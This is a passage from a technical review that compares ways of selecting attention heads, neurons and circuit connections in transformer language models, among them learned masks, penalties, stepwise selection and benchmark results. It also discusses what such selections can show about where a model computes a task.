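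In that experiment, however, Voita and colleagues continued to train the encoder together with the gates, and some functions moved to other heads as the number of heads fell. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations. The result is therefore evidence about how few heads the encoder needs once it has adapted. Finding out which heads matter in an existing model requires keeping its weights fixed.

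Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, do this for the connections between components. A closed gate replaces what one component passes to another with the value from a corrupted prompt, and the task loss is the difference between the output probabilities of the circuit and those of the full model. In place of a fixed price, they use a target t for the share of connections to remove. If the current share is r, the loss includes

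λ₁·(t − r) + λ₂·(t − r)²

Gradient descent adjusts the gates to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the push towards the target grows as long as the search misses it. The squared term can let the search reach sizes that a fixed penalty skips, as in the four-head example. The target rises gradually from 0 during training.

The search still tended to stop short of the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting the target t above 1, a share that no circuit can reach. The search also had trouble removing enough connections when only the connections had gates, so they added a second set of gates that removes all of a component's outgoing connections at once.

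Optimising weights for connections takes more memory than for heads. Each component may receive a different mixture of original and corrupted inputs, so the program has to store the outputs of all earlier components separately instead of adding them into one stream. Bhaskar and colleagues spread the work over several graphics cards for CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million connections.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) shortens the search by first scoring every connection with attribution patching and discarding those with low scores. The threshold must be low enough to keep connections that matter only in combination, because later optimisation cannot recover discarded connections.

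### Fixed and rising penalties

*Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) optimises the selection variables directly, without adding noise to the gates, and clips them to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. Others call the method desiderata-based component masking (DCM). A desideratum is a required effect of the edit, specified by an original prompt, an alternative prompt and a target answer.

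One study looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that retrieve the value of a variable in prompts such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =". Inserting activations from a prompt with a different x into these components had to change the answer to match that prompt, while inserting activations from a prompt with minus instead of plus had to leave the answer unchanged. The candidates were all 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edit affected only their output at the last token.

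With both requirements, the search selected nine heads and one MLP block. On new prompts, editing these ten components produced the intended answer in 84% of cases for the first requirement and 82% for the second. With only the first requirement, the search again selected ten components, but all were MLP blocks late in the network, and the success rates were 93% and 11%. Those blocks probably write the finished answer, so replacing their output changes the answer whichever part of the prompt differs. An objective for the whole set can therefore include conditions on what the edit must not change. Separate scores can too, but components that each meet a condition alone may not meet it together.

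The 1,640 variables far outnumbered the 90 training examples, so the search could easily have fitted chance patterns in them. The test on another 90 examples is evidence against serious overfitting. Bhaskar and colleagues use separate data for search and testing for the same reason, and note that earlier work on circuits did not. In their main experiments, Yan and colleagues optimise and report their metric on the same data, in one case only 44 sentences. Their baselines also use these data to select components, but gradient descent can exploit chance patterns among combinations of components, which a ranking of single components can't.

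DCM uses an ℓ0.5-type penalty, which is proportional to Σ√mᵢ when written in terms of the selection variables mᵢ. It pushes each variable down with strength λ/(2√mᵢ), which is large near 0 and smallest at 1, and it never pushes a variable up towards 1. A variable can therefore settle at an intermediate value if the last part of its component's edit adds little to the metric.

Intermediate weights matter when they are rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose twenty independent components each contribute 1 at full weight, and all end at a weight of 0.45. Together they contribute 9 before rounding at a threshold of 0.5 and nothing afterwards. Davies and colleagues report that rounding usually made little difference in their experiments, whereas Yan and colleagues found that DCM left many weights far from 0 and 1 and reached only certain set sizes. These findings are compatible because the settings differed.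 In the comparison that tracks intermediate weights, Yan and colleagues ran DCM on GPT-2 with a penalty of λ = 0.00001, while Davies and colleagues had used 0.03 with a different metric. A fixed penalty can also skip set sizes even when rounding introduces no error. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, later used DCM because it takes much less computation than patching components one by one and can find groups that work together.

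Yan and colleagues' own method, PGB-CT (penalised gradient-based causal tracing), adds a term that penalises intermediate values directly. It minimises

1/(1 + f) + λ₁·Σmᵢ + λ₂·Σmᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The second sum is largest when every variable is 0.5, and 0 when all are 0 or 1. The slope of the whole penalty for one variable is λ₁ + λ₂ − 2λ₂·mᵢ, which changes sign at

m* = ½·(1 + λ₁/λ₂)

Above this tipping point, the penalty pushes the variable towards 1, and below it, towards 0. With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.001, the tipping point is 0.55. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the tipping point is 1, and the penalty pushes every intermediate value towards 0.

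All variables start at 0.5, where the second sum has no slope and only λ₁ pushes them down. Both penalties then increase linearly with each epoch (one pass through the data). Yan and colleagues found that high initial penalties gave worse results, as one would expect, because a large λ₂ fixes the choice before the gradients reflect the interactions. After every epoch, the algorithm counts the variables above 0.5 and stops if there are at most k. The budget appears only in this stopping rule, not in the objective, so the final set can be smaller than k if several components drop out in the same epoch.

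Raising the per-head penalty gradually and stopping when the budget is met can find a set that is not the single best set at any fixed penalty. Suppose the four-head example omits λ₂ and the transformation of f, and the penalty rises slowly from 0. At first the weights of all four heads rise to 1. B drops out when the penalty passes 0.2, and the gradient for A returns to 5. A drops out when the penalty passes 5. C and D remain, because each has a gradient of 8 while the other is present, and with a budget of two the search stops. The pair is only a local optimum, since editing no heads would score better at this penalty, but it is the right answer for the budget.

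This path resembles backward selection and can likewise discard a strong component early because others duplicate it. The λ₂ term also makes late removals harder. At mᵢ = 1 the downward push is λ₁ − λ₂, so if λ₂ ≥ λ₁, raising both won't remove a component whose effect on the metric is still positive.

The transformation 1/(1 + f) keeps the gradients from becoming very large when the metric does, as can happen with a ratio of probabilities. It also makes the same λ₁ a much stronger penalty, relative to the benefit of increasing f, when f is large. Raising f by a small amount d lowers the objective by about d/(1 + f)², which is 0.83·d at f = 0.1 but only 0.0001·d at f = 99.

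The outcome also depends on what counts as one component. When Yan and colleagues searched over individual neurons and attention heads together, the algorithm selected almost only neurons. GPT-2 medium has 64 times as many neurons as heads, and the neurons' combined effect is far stronger. When they treated each layer's neurons as one component, the selected sets included both neurons and heads.

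The main practical drawback of joint optimisation is tuning. Yan and colleagues searched over a grid of values for λ₁ and λ₂ and used different learning rates for heads and neurons. In a similar search for circuits, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) ran 256 pruning jobs, in 32 rounds of eight, to choose the settings. These extra runs reduce the speed advantage over ranking, which has no such settings.

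Another way to reach a target size is to choose the rounding threshold after optimisation. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) uses binary search to find the threshold that removes close to 98% of the connections in a small transformer. This gives the right count, but it can fully include a connection whose variable was only 0.3, and the remaining connections may not form a path from input to output. After any rounding, one should measure the effect of the final set again.

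### Straight-through masks of a fixed size

Another way to avoid the rounding problem is to use full edits throughout the search. A straight-through mask applies a yes-or-no choice in the forward pass but calculates gradients as if the variable were continuous. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, use this to select exactly k heads. Each head has a learned number wᵢ and a soft score sᵢ = sigmoid(wᵢ/T), and its selection variable is

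mᵢ = hard(sᵢ) + sᵢ − stopgrad(sᵢ)

The function hard gives 1 to the k highest scores and 0 to the others. The function stopgrad leaves a number unchanged but makes it a constant in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the last two terms cancel, so mᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, neither hard nor stopgrad(sᵢ) contributes a gradient, so the gradient reaches wᵢ through sᵢ. The temperature T falls from 1 to 0.1 during training, which moves the soft scores closer to 0 and 1.

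A head that is not currently selected also gets a gradient, which estimates the benefit of adding it to the current set. In the four-head example, if the search starts with A and B, the gradients for A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.2, 2 and 2, so the scores for C and D rise faster and one of them replaces B. If C replaces B, the gradients become 5, 0.2, 2 and 8, and D's score rises fastest. D may then replace C instead of A, because C's gradient is only 2. With A and D selected, C has the gradient of 8. The search can alternate between these two sets without ever selecting C and D together. If it does select them, it stays there, because their gradients are 8 each, compared with 5 for A and 4.8 for B.

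Fixing the size of the set thus gives the problem the right optimum, but the search can still miss it. Random noise can help by making the search occasionally try other combinations. During training, *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adds this noise to each head's score before taking the K highest.

Louizos and colleagues point out that the gradient is also biased, because it leaves out the step from the soft score to the hard choice. Like the gradient scores in separate scoring, it can give a wrong estimate of the effect of a full edit, but here the gradients are computed with many different sets of components edited, instead of only on the unedited model.

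Zou and colleagues used the method to find heads that control whether a model reports a change to its own activations. They added a concept vector to the activations at one of ten positions in the prompt and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". One mask selected heads that make the model report a position when given their activations from a run with the vector. A second mask selected heads that make the model answer "none" when given their activations from a run without it. The search covered a few middle layers, with 224 candidate heads in Qwen3-4B and 128 each in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

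A fixed-size mask needs a value for k, the number of heads it selects. The researchers trained masks of seven sizes from 1 to 64 and compared each with ten random sets of the same size from the same layers. They chose 32, the smallest size at which both masks clearly did better than random heads in all three models. They trained the two masks independently, and the selections shared 16 to 18 of their 32 heads, compared with about 5 to 8 expected by chance. This overlap is some evidence that the selected sets are not arbitrary, though repeating the same search from other starting values would test this more directly.

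Other versions let the number of heads switched off vary. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) learns a number ℓ for each head and keeps the head if ℓ plus random noise is positive, which happens with probability sigmoid(ℓ). A penalty discourages switching off many heads, so the number switched off again depends on the strength of the penalty.

*BOSCH* (2026) chooses which heads should attend only to nearby text, and fixes the share of heads that do. It treats the loss as a black box that it can evaluate for any yes-or-no assignment, without using gradients. This avoids soft values, biased gradients and the memory needed for backward passes. In general, though, each run of a black-box search gives one number for the whole set, while a backward pass gives a derivative for every head.

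### Causal head gating

The methods so far return one set of components. In Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, the aim is instead to sort all heads by their role in a task. Each head has a gate G between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, with 1 meaning that the head is intact. The model's weights stay frozen, and the gates minimise

−Σ log P(correct text) − λ·Σ logit(Gᵢ)

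where logit is the inverse of the sigmoid function. If Gᵢ is the sigmoid of a learned number, its logit is that number, so the second term pushes all of these numbers with the same force. A positive λ pushes the gates open, and a negative λ pushes them closed. The researchers limit the size of this term so that the prediction loss remains dominant.

They first fit the gates with λ = 0. Starting from that result, they fit them once with a positive λ, which gives G⁺, and once with a negative λ, which gives G⁻. The common start is important because two independent searches could settle on different sets of heads for reasons unrelated to the penalty. The two fits give three scores:

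| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the task needs it | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering: the task goes better without it | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant: it makes little difference | high | low | G⁺·(1 − G⁻) |

A head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.05 has an irrelevance score of 0.90. A single fit can't identify such a head. Its gate gets no gradient from the task, so it could end at any value, and a value near 1 would look like evidence that the task needs the head.

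The scores still depend on which other heads are open. Suppose either of two duplicate heads is enough for the task. Because the search favours closed gates, it closes one head and keeps the other open, labelling the first irrelevant and the second facilitating. A different starting point can reverse the labels. Nam and colleagues repeated the main fits with ten random seeds, and many heads changed roles from one seed to another.

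The facilitation score from a single fit is therefore not enough for selecting heads to ablate, because it finds only one of the two duplicates. Taking each head's highest score over many seeds would find both, but it would also mix heads from alternative circuits that don't need to go together.

### Weights that stay and weights that only select

After the optimisation, one can keep the fitted values in the model or use them only to choose components, and these two uses require different checks.

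If the fitted values are kept without rounding, they are applied directly as the edit, and no rounding error arises. For example, a variant of causal head gating fits one set of gates that preserves a model's performance on one form of a task while destroying it on another, and then applies these graded gates when it tests the model. *AttentionSwitch* trains the selection together with scaling factors that remain in the model. However, the number of edited components can be larger than the sum of the variables. If fifty heads each have mᵢ = 0.1, the sum is 5, but the edit changes all fifty heads.

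If the fitted values are used only to select components, the final set's effect under the full edit matters, not the effect of the partial edits during the search. The set can be chosen by rounding the values or by ranking the components by them. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) uses ranking. It trains masks that switch heads off to protect a model's answers from distracting text in the prompt, then takes the top 80 heads by learned score. The number 80 was chosen by testing different set sizes on data not used in the search.

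Ranking heads by score makes it easy to compare set sizes with a single search, but it brings back part of the problem with top-k. The search fits the scores for a set of one particular size, and the best set of 200 heads need not include the best 80. In the four-head example, a search with a penalty of 3 can end with A, C and D all at 1. Because their scores are tied, a cut to two heads keeps C and D only by chance, and the other two possible pairs are worth 7 instead of 10.

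## Measured quality of the selected sets

Joint optimisation is worth its extra tuning only if it finds better sets than simpler methods do. Yan and colleagues compared it with ranking and stepwise selection for choosing attention heads, using the gender-bias edit and metric described earlier.

### Attention heads

The table gives results for GPT-2 medium on WinoGender, a set of sentences that link pronouns to occupations. The model has 384 heads, so 10% is 38 heads. The random row shows the best of 1,000 random sets of each size.

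| Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.173 | 7.23 |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Stepwise selection | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
| Joint optimisation | 0.203 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.233 | 1.56 |

Joint optimisation beats top-k by 6% when 10% of heads are edited and by 14% when 40% are. The differences look small because one head accounts for most of the effect. Editing the best head alone gives 0.189. In the 10% set, the other 37 heads add 0.002 under top-k, 0.014 under joint optimisation and 0.019 under stepwise selection. On WinoBias, a similar dataset, the best head alone scores 0.377 and the top 38 heads together score 0.374.

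In six of the seven models compared, joint optimisation beat top-k at all four set sizes on both datasets, by between 1% and 14%. Yan and colleagues say that the gap grows with model size. The absolute difference generally does, but the effects themselves are also often larger in the larger models. On WinoGender at 10%, the advantage was 3% in DistilGPT2, 6% in GPT-2 medium and 3% in GPT-2 XL.

Stepwise selection beat joint optimisation in 22 of the 24 results and tied in the other two. The sets chosen by joint optimisation scored at most 4% lower, and joint optimisation took far less time. The comparison covers only the three smallest models because runs longer than two days were left out.

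Stepwise selection took 357 minutes to select 40% of the heads, but stopping at 10% would take about 30% as many evaluations, or roughly 105 minutes. Joint optimisation needs suitable penalty strengths, and trying two settings on GPT-2 medium takes longer than top-k. Joint optimisation is more clearly faster on GPT-2 XL, where it took 3.5 minutes and top-k took 29.

Llama-3.2-1B is the exception. On WinoGender, with 10% of its heads selected, top-k scored 0.450 and joint optimisation scored 0.366. At 20%, top-k fell to 0.416 and joint optimisation rose to 0.444. But the budget is an upper limit, so someone allowed 20% of the heads could still use the 10% top-k set, which scored higher than either 20% set.

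At 40%, the joint score in Llama rose from 0.477 to 2.449. The metric averages relative changes over 44 sentences, so one sentence whose ratio rose by about 87 times its original value could account for the whole increase. On WinoBias, joint optimisation scored best at every size in Llama, and top-k at 10% (0.279) scored below the best random set (0.322).

The methods also selected different heads. In GPT-2 small, the joint selection had a Jaccard similarity (shared heads divided by all heads in either set) of 0.64 with the stepwise selection and 0.44 with top-k. For sets of 28 heads, about 20% of the model's heads, that means about 22 and 17 shared heads, compared with about five for two random sets. On WinoBias, the joint set of this size had an effect of 0.115 and the top-k set 0.111, a difference of only 4%, even though more than a third of their heads differed.

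These scores come from the same sentences that the methods used to choose the heads. For WinoBias, Yan and colleagues used 160 development sentences, although a test split of 130 was available. Reusing the sentences may especially favour stepwise selection, which compares about 47,000 sets on the way to 40% and so has many chances to pick one that scores well by luck. Its small lead over joint optimisation might therefore disappear on new sentences.

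### Neurons and a ratio without an upper limit

The gap is much larger for MLP neurons. The Professions dataset has 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". The edit inserts neuron outputs from "The man said that". The metric is the relative change in the ratio of the probability of "he" to the probability of "she".

| Share of neurons | DistilGPT2, top-k | DistilGPT2, joint | GPT-2 small, top-k | GPT-2 small, joint |
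|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5% | 14.9 | 11.8 | 30.2 | 47.5 |
| Up to 5% | 47.2 | 58.3 | 84.7 | 146.4 |
| Up to 10% | 103.8 | 313.2 | 127.3 | 1,320.3 |
| Up to 15% | 149.3 | 2,308.1 | 140.8 | 8,654.8 |

Top-k wins only for the smallest set in DistilGPT2. At 10% in GPT-2 small, joint optimisation scores ten times as high.

However, the ratio has no upper limit, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a more useful edit. Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.4 after "The nurse said that" and "he" has 0.1. The ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.25, and the two words become equally likely when the metric reaches 3. At 1,320, "he" is about 330 times as likely as "she", which is a far stronger bias in the opposite direction. The ratio also does not measure whether the model still gives either word a reasonable probability. In GPT-2 XL, the metric reached 6.6 × 10¹¹, which can only happen if the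 probability in the denominator is close to zero on some prompts.

The gap between the methods looks smaller on a logarithmic scale. Top-k's 127 corresponds to multiplying the ratio by about 10^2.1, and the joint search's 1,320 to multiplying it by about 10^3.1. Removing bias would instead require minimising the distance between the logarithm of the ratio and zero, and either method could use that objective.

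Yan and colleagues report a similar gap on 200 factual prompts, with scores of 108 for top-k and 8,376 for joint optimisation at 10% of the neurons in GPT-2 small. But they define the metric for factual prompts as a drop in probability, which can't exceed 1. These scores must come from a different calculation, so they are hard to interpret.

### Learned masks for circuits

Circuit searches usually look for a circuit that behaves like the full model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes a learned mask for this search, called uniform gradient sampling (UGS). Each connection has a learned probability θ of belonging to the circuit. On each example, UGS ablates the connection by a random partial amount with probability θ(1 − θ), and otherwise keeps or ablates it completely. Only examples where the connection is partly ablated supply a gradient for θ.

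The method partly ablates a connection on 25% of examples at θ = 0.5 and on 9% at θ = 0.9. So when it measures the gradient for one connection, most of the others are fully on or fully off, as they will be in the final circuit.

The comparison used GPT-2 small on two tasks, completing a sentence with the correct name and completing a range of years with a later year. UGS competed with three other methods:

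- Attribution patching ranks connections by separate gradient scores.
- ACDC goes through the connections in order and removes each one whose removal raises the loss by less than a threshold, given those already removed.
- Hard-concrete gates optimise all connections together.

UGS had the lowest loss at every circuit size on both tasks. On the name task, it found a circuit of 385 connections with a KL divergence (a measure of how much its predictions differ from the full model's) of 0.220. This circuit had 52% fewer connections than the smallest ACDC circuit with similar loss, and 48% lower loss than the best ACDC circuit of similar size.

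ACDC accounts for interactions, but it is weaker than the stepwise selection that beat joint optimisation on heads, because it evaluates one connection at a time without comparing all the remaining candidates. The result for hard-concrete gates is more informative because they also optimise connections jointly. Their higher loss shows that the way a joint search samples partial ablations also affects the result.

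Bhaskar and colleagues report an improvement of similar size for their learned mask, Edge Pruning. The circuits it found in GPT-2 had fewer than half as many connections as those found by earlier methods and were equally faithful.

The replacement value can matter as much as the search. At 1,000 connections on the name task, the best UGS circuit with optimised constants had 32% lower loss than the best with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The comparison with optimised constants also gives learned masks an advantage, because their search can adjust the constants, while the ACDC and attribution-patching circuits used there come from a search with counterfactual ablation.

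### A common benchmark

Researchers who propose a method usually run the comparison themselves, often on a few tasks in GPT-2. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For circuits, it covers four tasks and four models and fixes the counterfactual prompt for each example. It provides separate data for finding circuits, tuning a method and testing it. It also has a private test set, which for the name task contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

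The benchmark measures a circuit by the difference between two logits, one for the correct answer and one for the answer to the counterfactual prompt. If m is this difference,

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(everything ablated)]

Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarise the resulting curve with two measures. The circuit-model distance (CMD), reported earlier for the integer program, is the area between the curve and its ideal value of 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better.

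The first three columns below give the distance for the tasks on which every method could be run. The last column is for a model with a known circuit and gives the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so higher is better.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
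| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

UGS does well on the name task but does not have the best score in any column, and it is clearly worse than the gradient methods on multiple choice. It also needed too much memory for the larger models. Integrated gradients on inputs performed best on average across the whole benchmark. These results contradict any general claim that joint optimisation finds better circuits than separate scoring.

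Exact patching measures each connection's separate effect without approximation, yet gradient estimates of those effects often give better circuits. On the known circuit, exact patching ranks connections worse than a random ordering does. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, and that separate effects may be poor predictors of what happens when many connections are ablated together.

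There may be another reason. With integrated gradients, many components change together along the path over which the method averages. Suppose instead that all selection variables rise together from 0 to 1, with only pairwise interactions. The average gradient for component i is then

∫₀¹ (sᵢ + t·Σⱼ Δᵢⱼ) dt = sᵢ + ½ Σⱼ Δᵢⱼ

A component's Shapley value picks out the best pair in the four-head example, where single edits do not. Integrated gradients on inputs follow a different path, so the result holds only by analogy. Still, a component's score can include some of its interactions with other components without a search over sets.

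*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient calculation in two of the benchmark's methods with a propagation rule called RelP, and reports that RelP works well for connections.

### A learned mask that leads the benchmark

In 2026, a learned mask took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report an average score of 5.6 on the private test data, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns one score sᵢ per component. At each training step, it draws a circuit size k at random and sets the gates to

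gᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c)

with c chosen so that the gates add up to k. It then adjusts the scores to improve the metric. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for example, give gates of 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18 when k is 2. When k is 1, the same scores give 0.53, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05.

The method needs no sparsity penalty, and a single run gives one ranking that covers every circuit size. However, each set must contain all the smaller ones. In the four-head example, the best single head is A but the best pair is C and D, so no ranking can give the best set at both sizes.

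On the public test data, the method beat every baseline that Arora and colleagues tuned, for both components and connections, by statistically significant margins. Two of the baselines were also learned masks, which had to be trained separately for different circuit sizes. Together, those runs took about 50 times as much computation as the method did.

The main score is the area under the faithfulness curve, which would be about 1 for circuits that matched the model at every size. The method's circuits score 5.6, so they favor the correct answer much more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they omit components that suppress it. Their distance from the model is at least 4.6, the difference between 5.6 and 1, while the random circuits that Mueller and colleagues tested had distances of around 0.7. The method is therefore best at finding components that promote the correct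 answer, but this result doesn't show that its circuits are faithful.

The training objective also closely matches the score, because drawing k uniformly and maximising the logit difference is almost the same as maximising the area under the curve. UGS is instead optimised to preserve the model's behaviour, so Mueller and colleagues consider its weaker CPR results unsurprising. Some of the improvement between the two studies may therefore come from the objective rather than from a better search.

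Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the unbounded logit difference is a weakness of the metric, and they point out that large circuits dominate it. Circuit sizes between 50% and 100% take up half of the horizontal axis, and a random ranking gains about 0.25 from this range alone. They propose a second measure, compactness, which records how often the circuit scores the correct answer higher than the alternative and averages this over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Compactness gives small circuits more weight and can't exceed 1. They report that their method also performs well on it.

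### When training continues after the edit

The set with the better immediate effect can be the worse choice if the model trains further. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, found such a case in a language model with 144 attention heads. Halfway through training, they fixed the attention weights of 36 heads at their averages over a set of texts. These heads still passed on information from the current text, but where they attended no longer depended on it.

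Two of the scores they tested for choosing these heads are attention variance and residual cosine. Attention variance measures how much a head's attention weights differ between texts. Residual cosine measures how much replacing the head's attention pattern changes the direction of the residual stream. The table compares the two scores by the increase in perplexity.

| Measurement | Attention variance | Residual cosine |
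|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the cost of replacing one head | 0.723 | 0.810 |
| Average cost of replacing one selected head | 0.058% | 0.033% |
| Cost of replacing all 36, before further training | 5.092% | 4.136% |
| Cost of replacing all 36, after further training | 0.665% | 0.792% |

Residual cosine predicts how much replacing a single head hurts performance better than variance does, and the set it selects also performs better immediately after all the heads in the set are replaced together. After 2,500 more training steps, however, the set selected by variance performs better. The two sets share 23 heads, so the difference in performance comes from the other 13 in each.

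The heads interact strongly, so replacing many of them together reduces quality far more than the separate tests suggest. Multiplying the average drop in quality from replacing a single head by 36 gives about 1.2% for residual cosine and 2.1% for variance, while the measured joint drops are 4.1% and 5.1%. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured single and joint drops on different texts.

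Li and colleagues say the reversal may come from interactions, from adaptation during training, or from both. Interactions at the moment of replacement alone can't explain it, since the residual-cosine set was still ahead after all 36 heads had changed. The order reversed only when the remaining weights adapted. A joint search that minimised the immediate loss would also have ranked the residual-cosine set above the variance set.

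The final difference is 0.126 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.102 to 0.150. This interval accounts for variation between evaluation texts but not between training runs. In a separate test with three training runs, the disadvantage of using the variance set had a standard error of 0.067 points, so more runs could make the difference larger or smaller.

Which score works best also depends on the edit. Low attention variance identifies heads whose attention patterns can be held fixed, but it is less reliable for choosing heads to remove. Over three runs, pruning by Michel's gradient score gave lower perplexity than fixing or removing the low-variance heads.

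### What a fair comparison needs

Two methods have an equal budget only if they count size in the same way. The benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, which puts circuits made of whole components at a disadvantage. On the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching has a distance of 0.03 when it selects connections and 0.38 when it selects components. Comparing a learned mask over connections with a ranking of heads would therefore mix the effect of the selection method with the effect of the unit selected. Both methods should also be allowed to return fewer components than the budget.

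A comparison at equal compute has to include tuning and memory. Stepwise selection took 357 minutes on GPT-2 medium. In that time, joint optimisation could run 229 times with different settings or starting points, or run once and then try to improve its set with swaps. At the speed of the single-head tests, a full round of swaps for 38 heads would take about 95 minutes. Yan and colleagues did not test joint optimisation followed by swaps, which might close the gap to stepwise selection at 10%.

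Which method performs better can depend on how compute is measured. Li and colleagues compared fixing the attention patterns of low-variance heads with removing those heads. The model with fixed patterns had lower perplexity after the same number of training tokens, but the pruned model had lower perplexity after the same training time, because it trains faster and had completed more steps.

The search and the test should use the same ablation and the same objective. The benchmark tests all circuits with counterfactual ablation. On the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching has a distance of 0.03 when it also uses counterfactual ablation to score connections, and 0.29 when it uses mean ablation. This difference is larger than most of those between joint and separate methods, even though the search algorithm is the same in both cases.

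The data need to be split into three parts: one for selecting the components, a held-out part for choosing penalty strengths and set size, and another held-out part for measuring the result. If the same held-out data serve both purposes, a method with more settings to tune has an unfair advantage. Learned masks also need several runs, because the selected components can vary with the starting point.

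A random baseline should show the average and the spread over many sets. The best of 1,000 random sets is the result of a search, yet it can still be easy to beat. On WinoGender, the best random set of 38 heads in GPT-2 medium scored 0.138, which is lower than the best head's score alone, although about 100 of the 1,000 sets must have contained that head. Roughly half of all heads lower the metric, so a random set contains many heads that reduce its score.

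A harder baseline would draw random sets only from heads that raise the metric when edited alone. If top-k or joint optimisation barely beats these sets, most of its success comes from choosing heads whose individual effects have the right sign. The random sets should also match the selected set's number of heads per layer, as in the fixed-attention study. In that study, random heads raised perplexity nearly twice as much as the heads selected by variance, so variance must identify more than the right layers.

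## Whether a jointly selected set shows what the model uses

In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) improved the language model SmolLM3's arithmetic by removing at most three of its 576 attention heads. They chose the heads on 2,000 problems and tested the edit on 1,000 others, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. The model does better without these heads, so it doesn't do its arithmetic in them.

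With circuits, it is more tempting to go from a measured effect to a claim about location. If a few heads can perform a task while all the others are off, it seems natural to conclude that the model does the task there. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The search found the best set, or one nearly as good.
- No very different set does equally well.
- The gates only removed computation and did not create any that the intact model lacks.
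- The result holds on new inputs.

Joint searches often miss the best set. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, stepwise selection usually found a slightly better set than the joint search did, and in GPT-2 small about a fifth of the heads in the stepwise set were not in the joint one. A set can therefore have nearly the same effect as a better one even though many of its members differ.

Choosing a circuit by its faithfulness score can also mean discarding a better one that the method has already found. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports an experiment that ran each circuit-discovery method with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. Some circuits with higher faithfulness performed worse on held-out prompts.

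### Ten fits of the same gates

Causal head gating gives direct evidence on whether the selected set is unique. It fits a gate for every head and sorts heads into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant. Nam and colleagues applied it to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated every fit with ten random seeds. Across the tasks, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one seed. The table gives the share of heads that counted as facilitating, with ranges over the four models.

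| Task | In every seed | In at least one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–4.5%, but 18.7% in the 8B model | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

If every seed gave the same heads, the two columns would be equal. For syntax, about 26% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5. If each seed picked 26% of heads at random, 95% of heads would be in at least one of the ten sets and about one in a million would be in all ten. The measured shares lie between those for identical and random picks, so the fits favour some heads over others. For mathematics, where about 53% of heads facilitated, random picks would put 0.2% of heads in all ten sets.

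Requiring a head to facilitate in every seed is a strict test. A head that facilitates in 90% of fits passes only 35% of the time, and would pass less often with more seeds. The average overlap between pairs of fits would be a better measure because it doesn't depend systematically on the number of seeds.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Self-repair makes this plausible. The rival explanation is that the optimisation is unstable, so the fits may stop at different points, some worse than others, and a head's label may reflect where a fit happened to stop.

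On syntax in the 1B model, 72% of heads facilitated in at least one seed and 57% interfered in at least one, so at least 29% did both. This overlap is compatible with both explanations. These heads may help some sets and harm others, or the penalty may fail to move an irrelevant head's gate from its value in the shared first fit. In the second case, the head counts as facilitating when that value is near 1 and as interfering when it is near 0.

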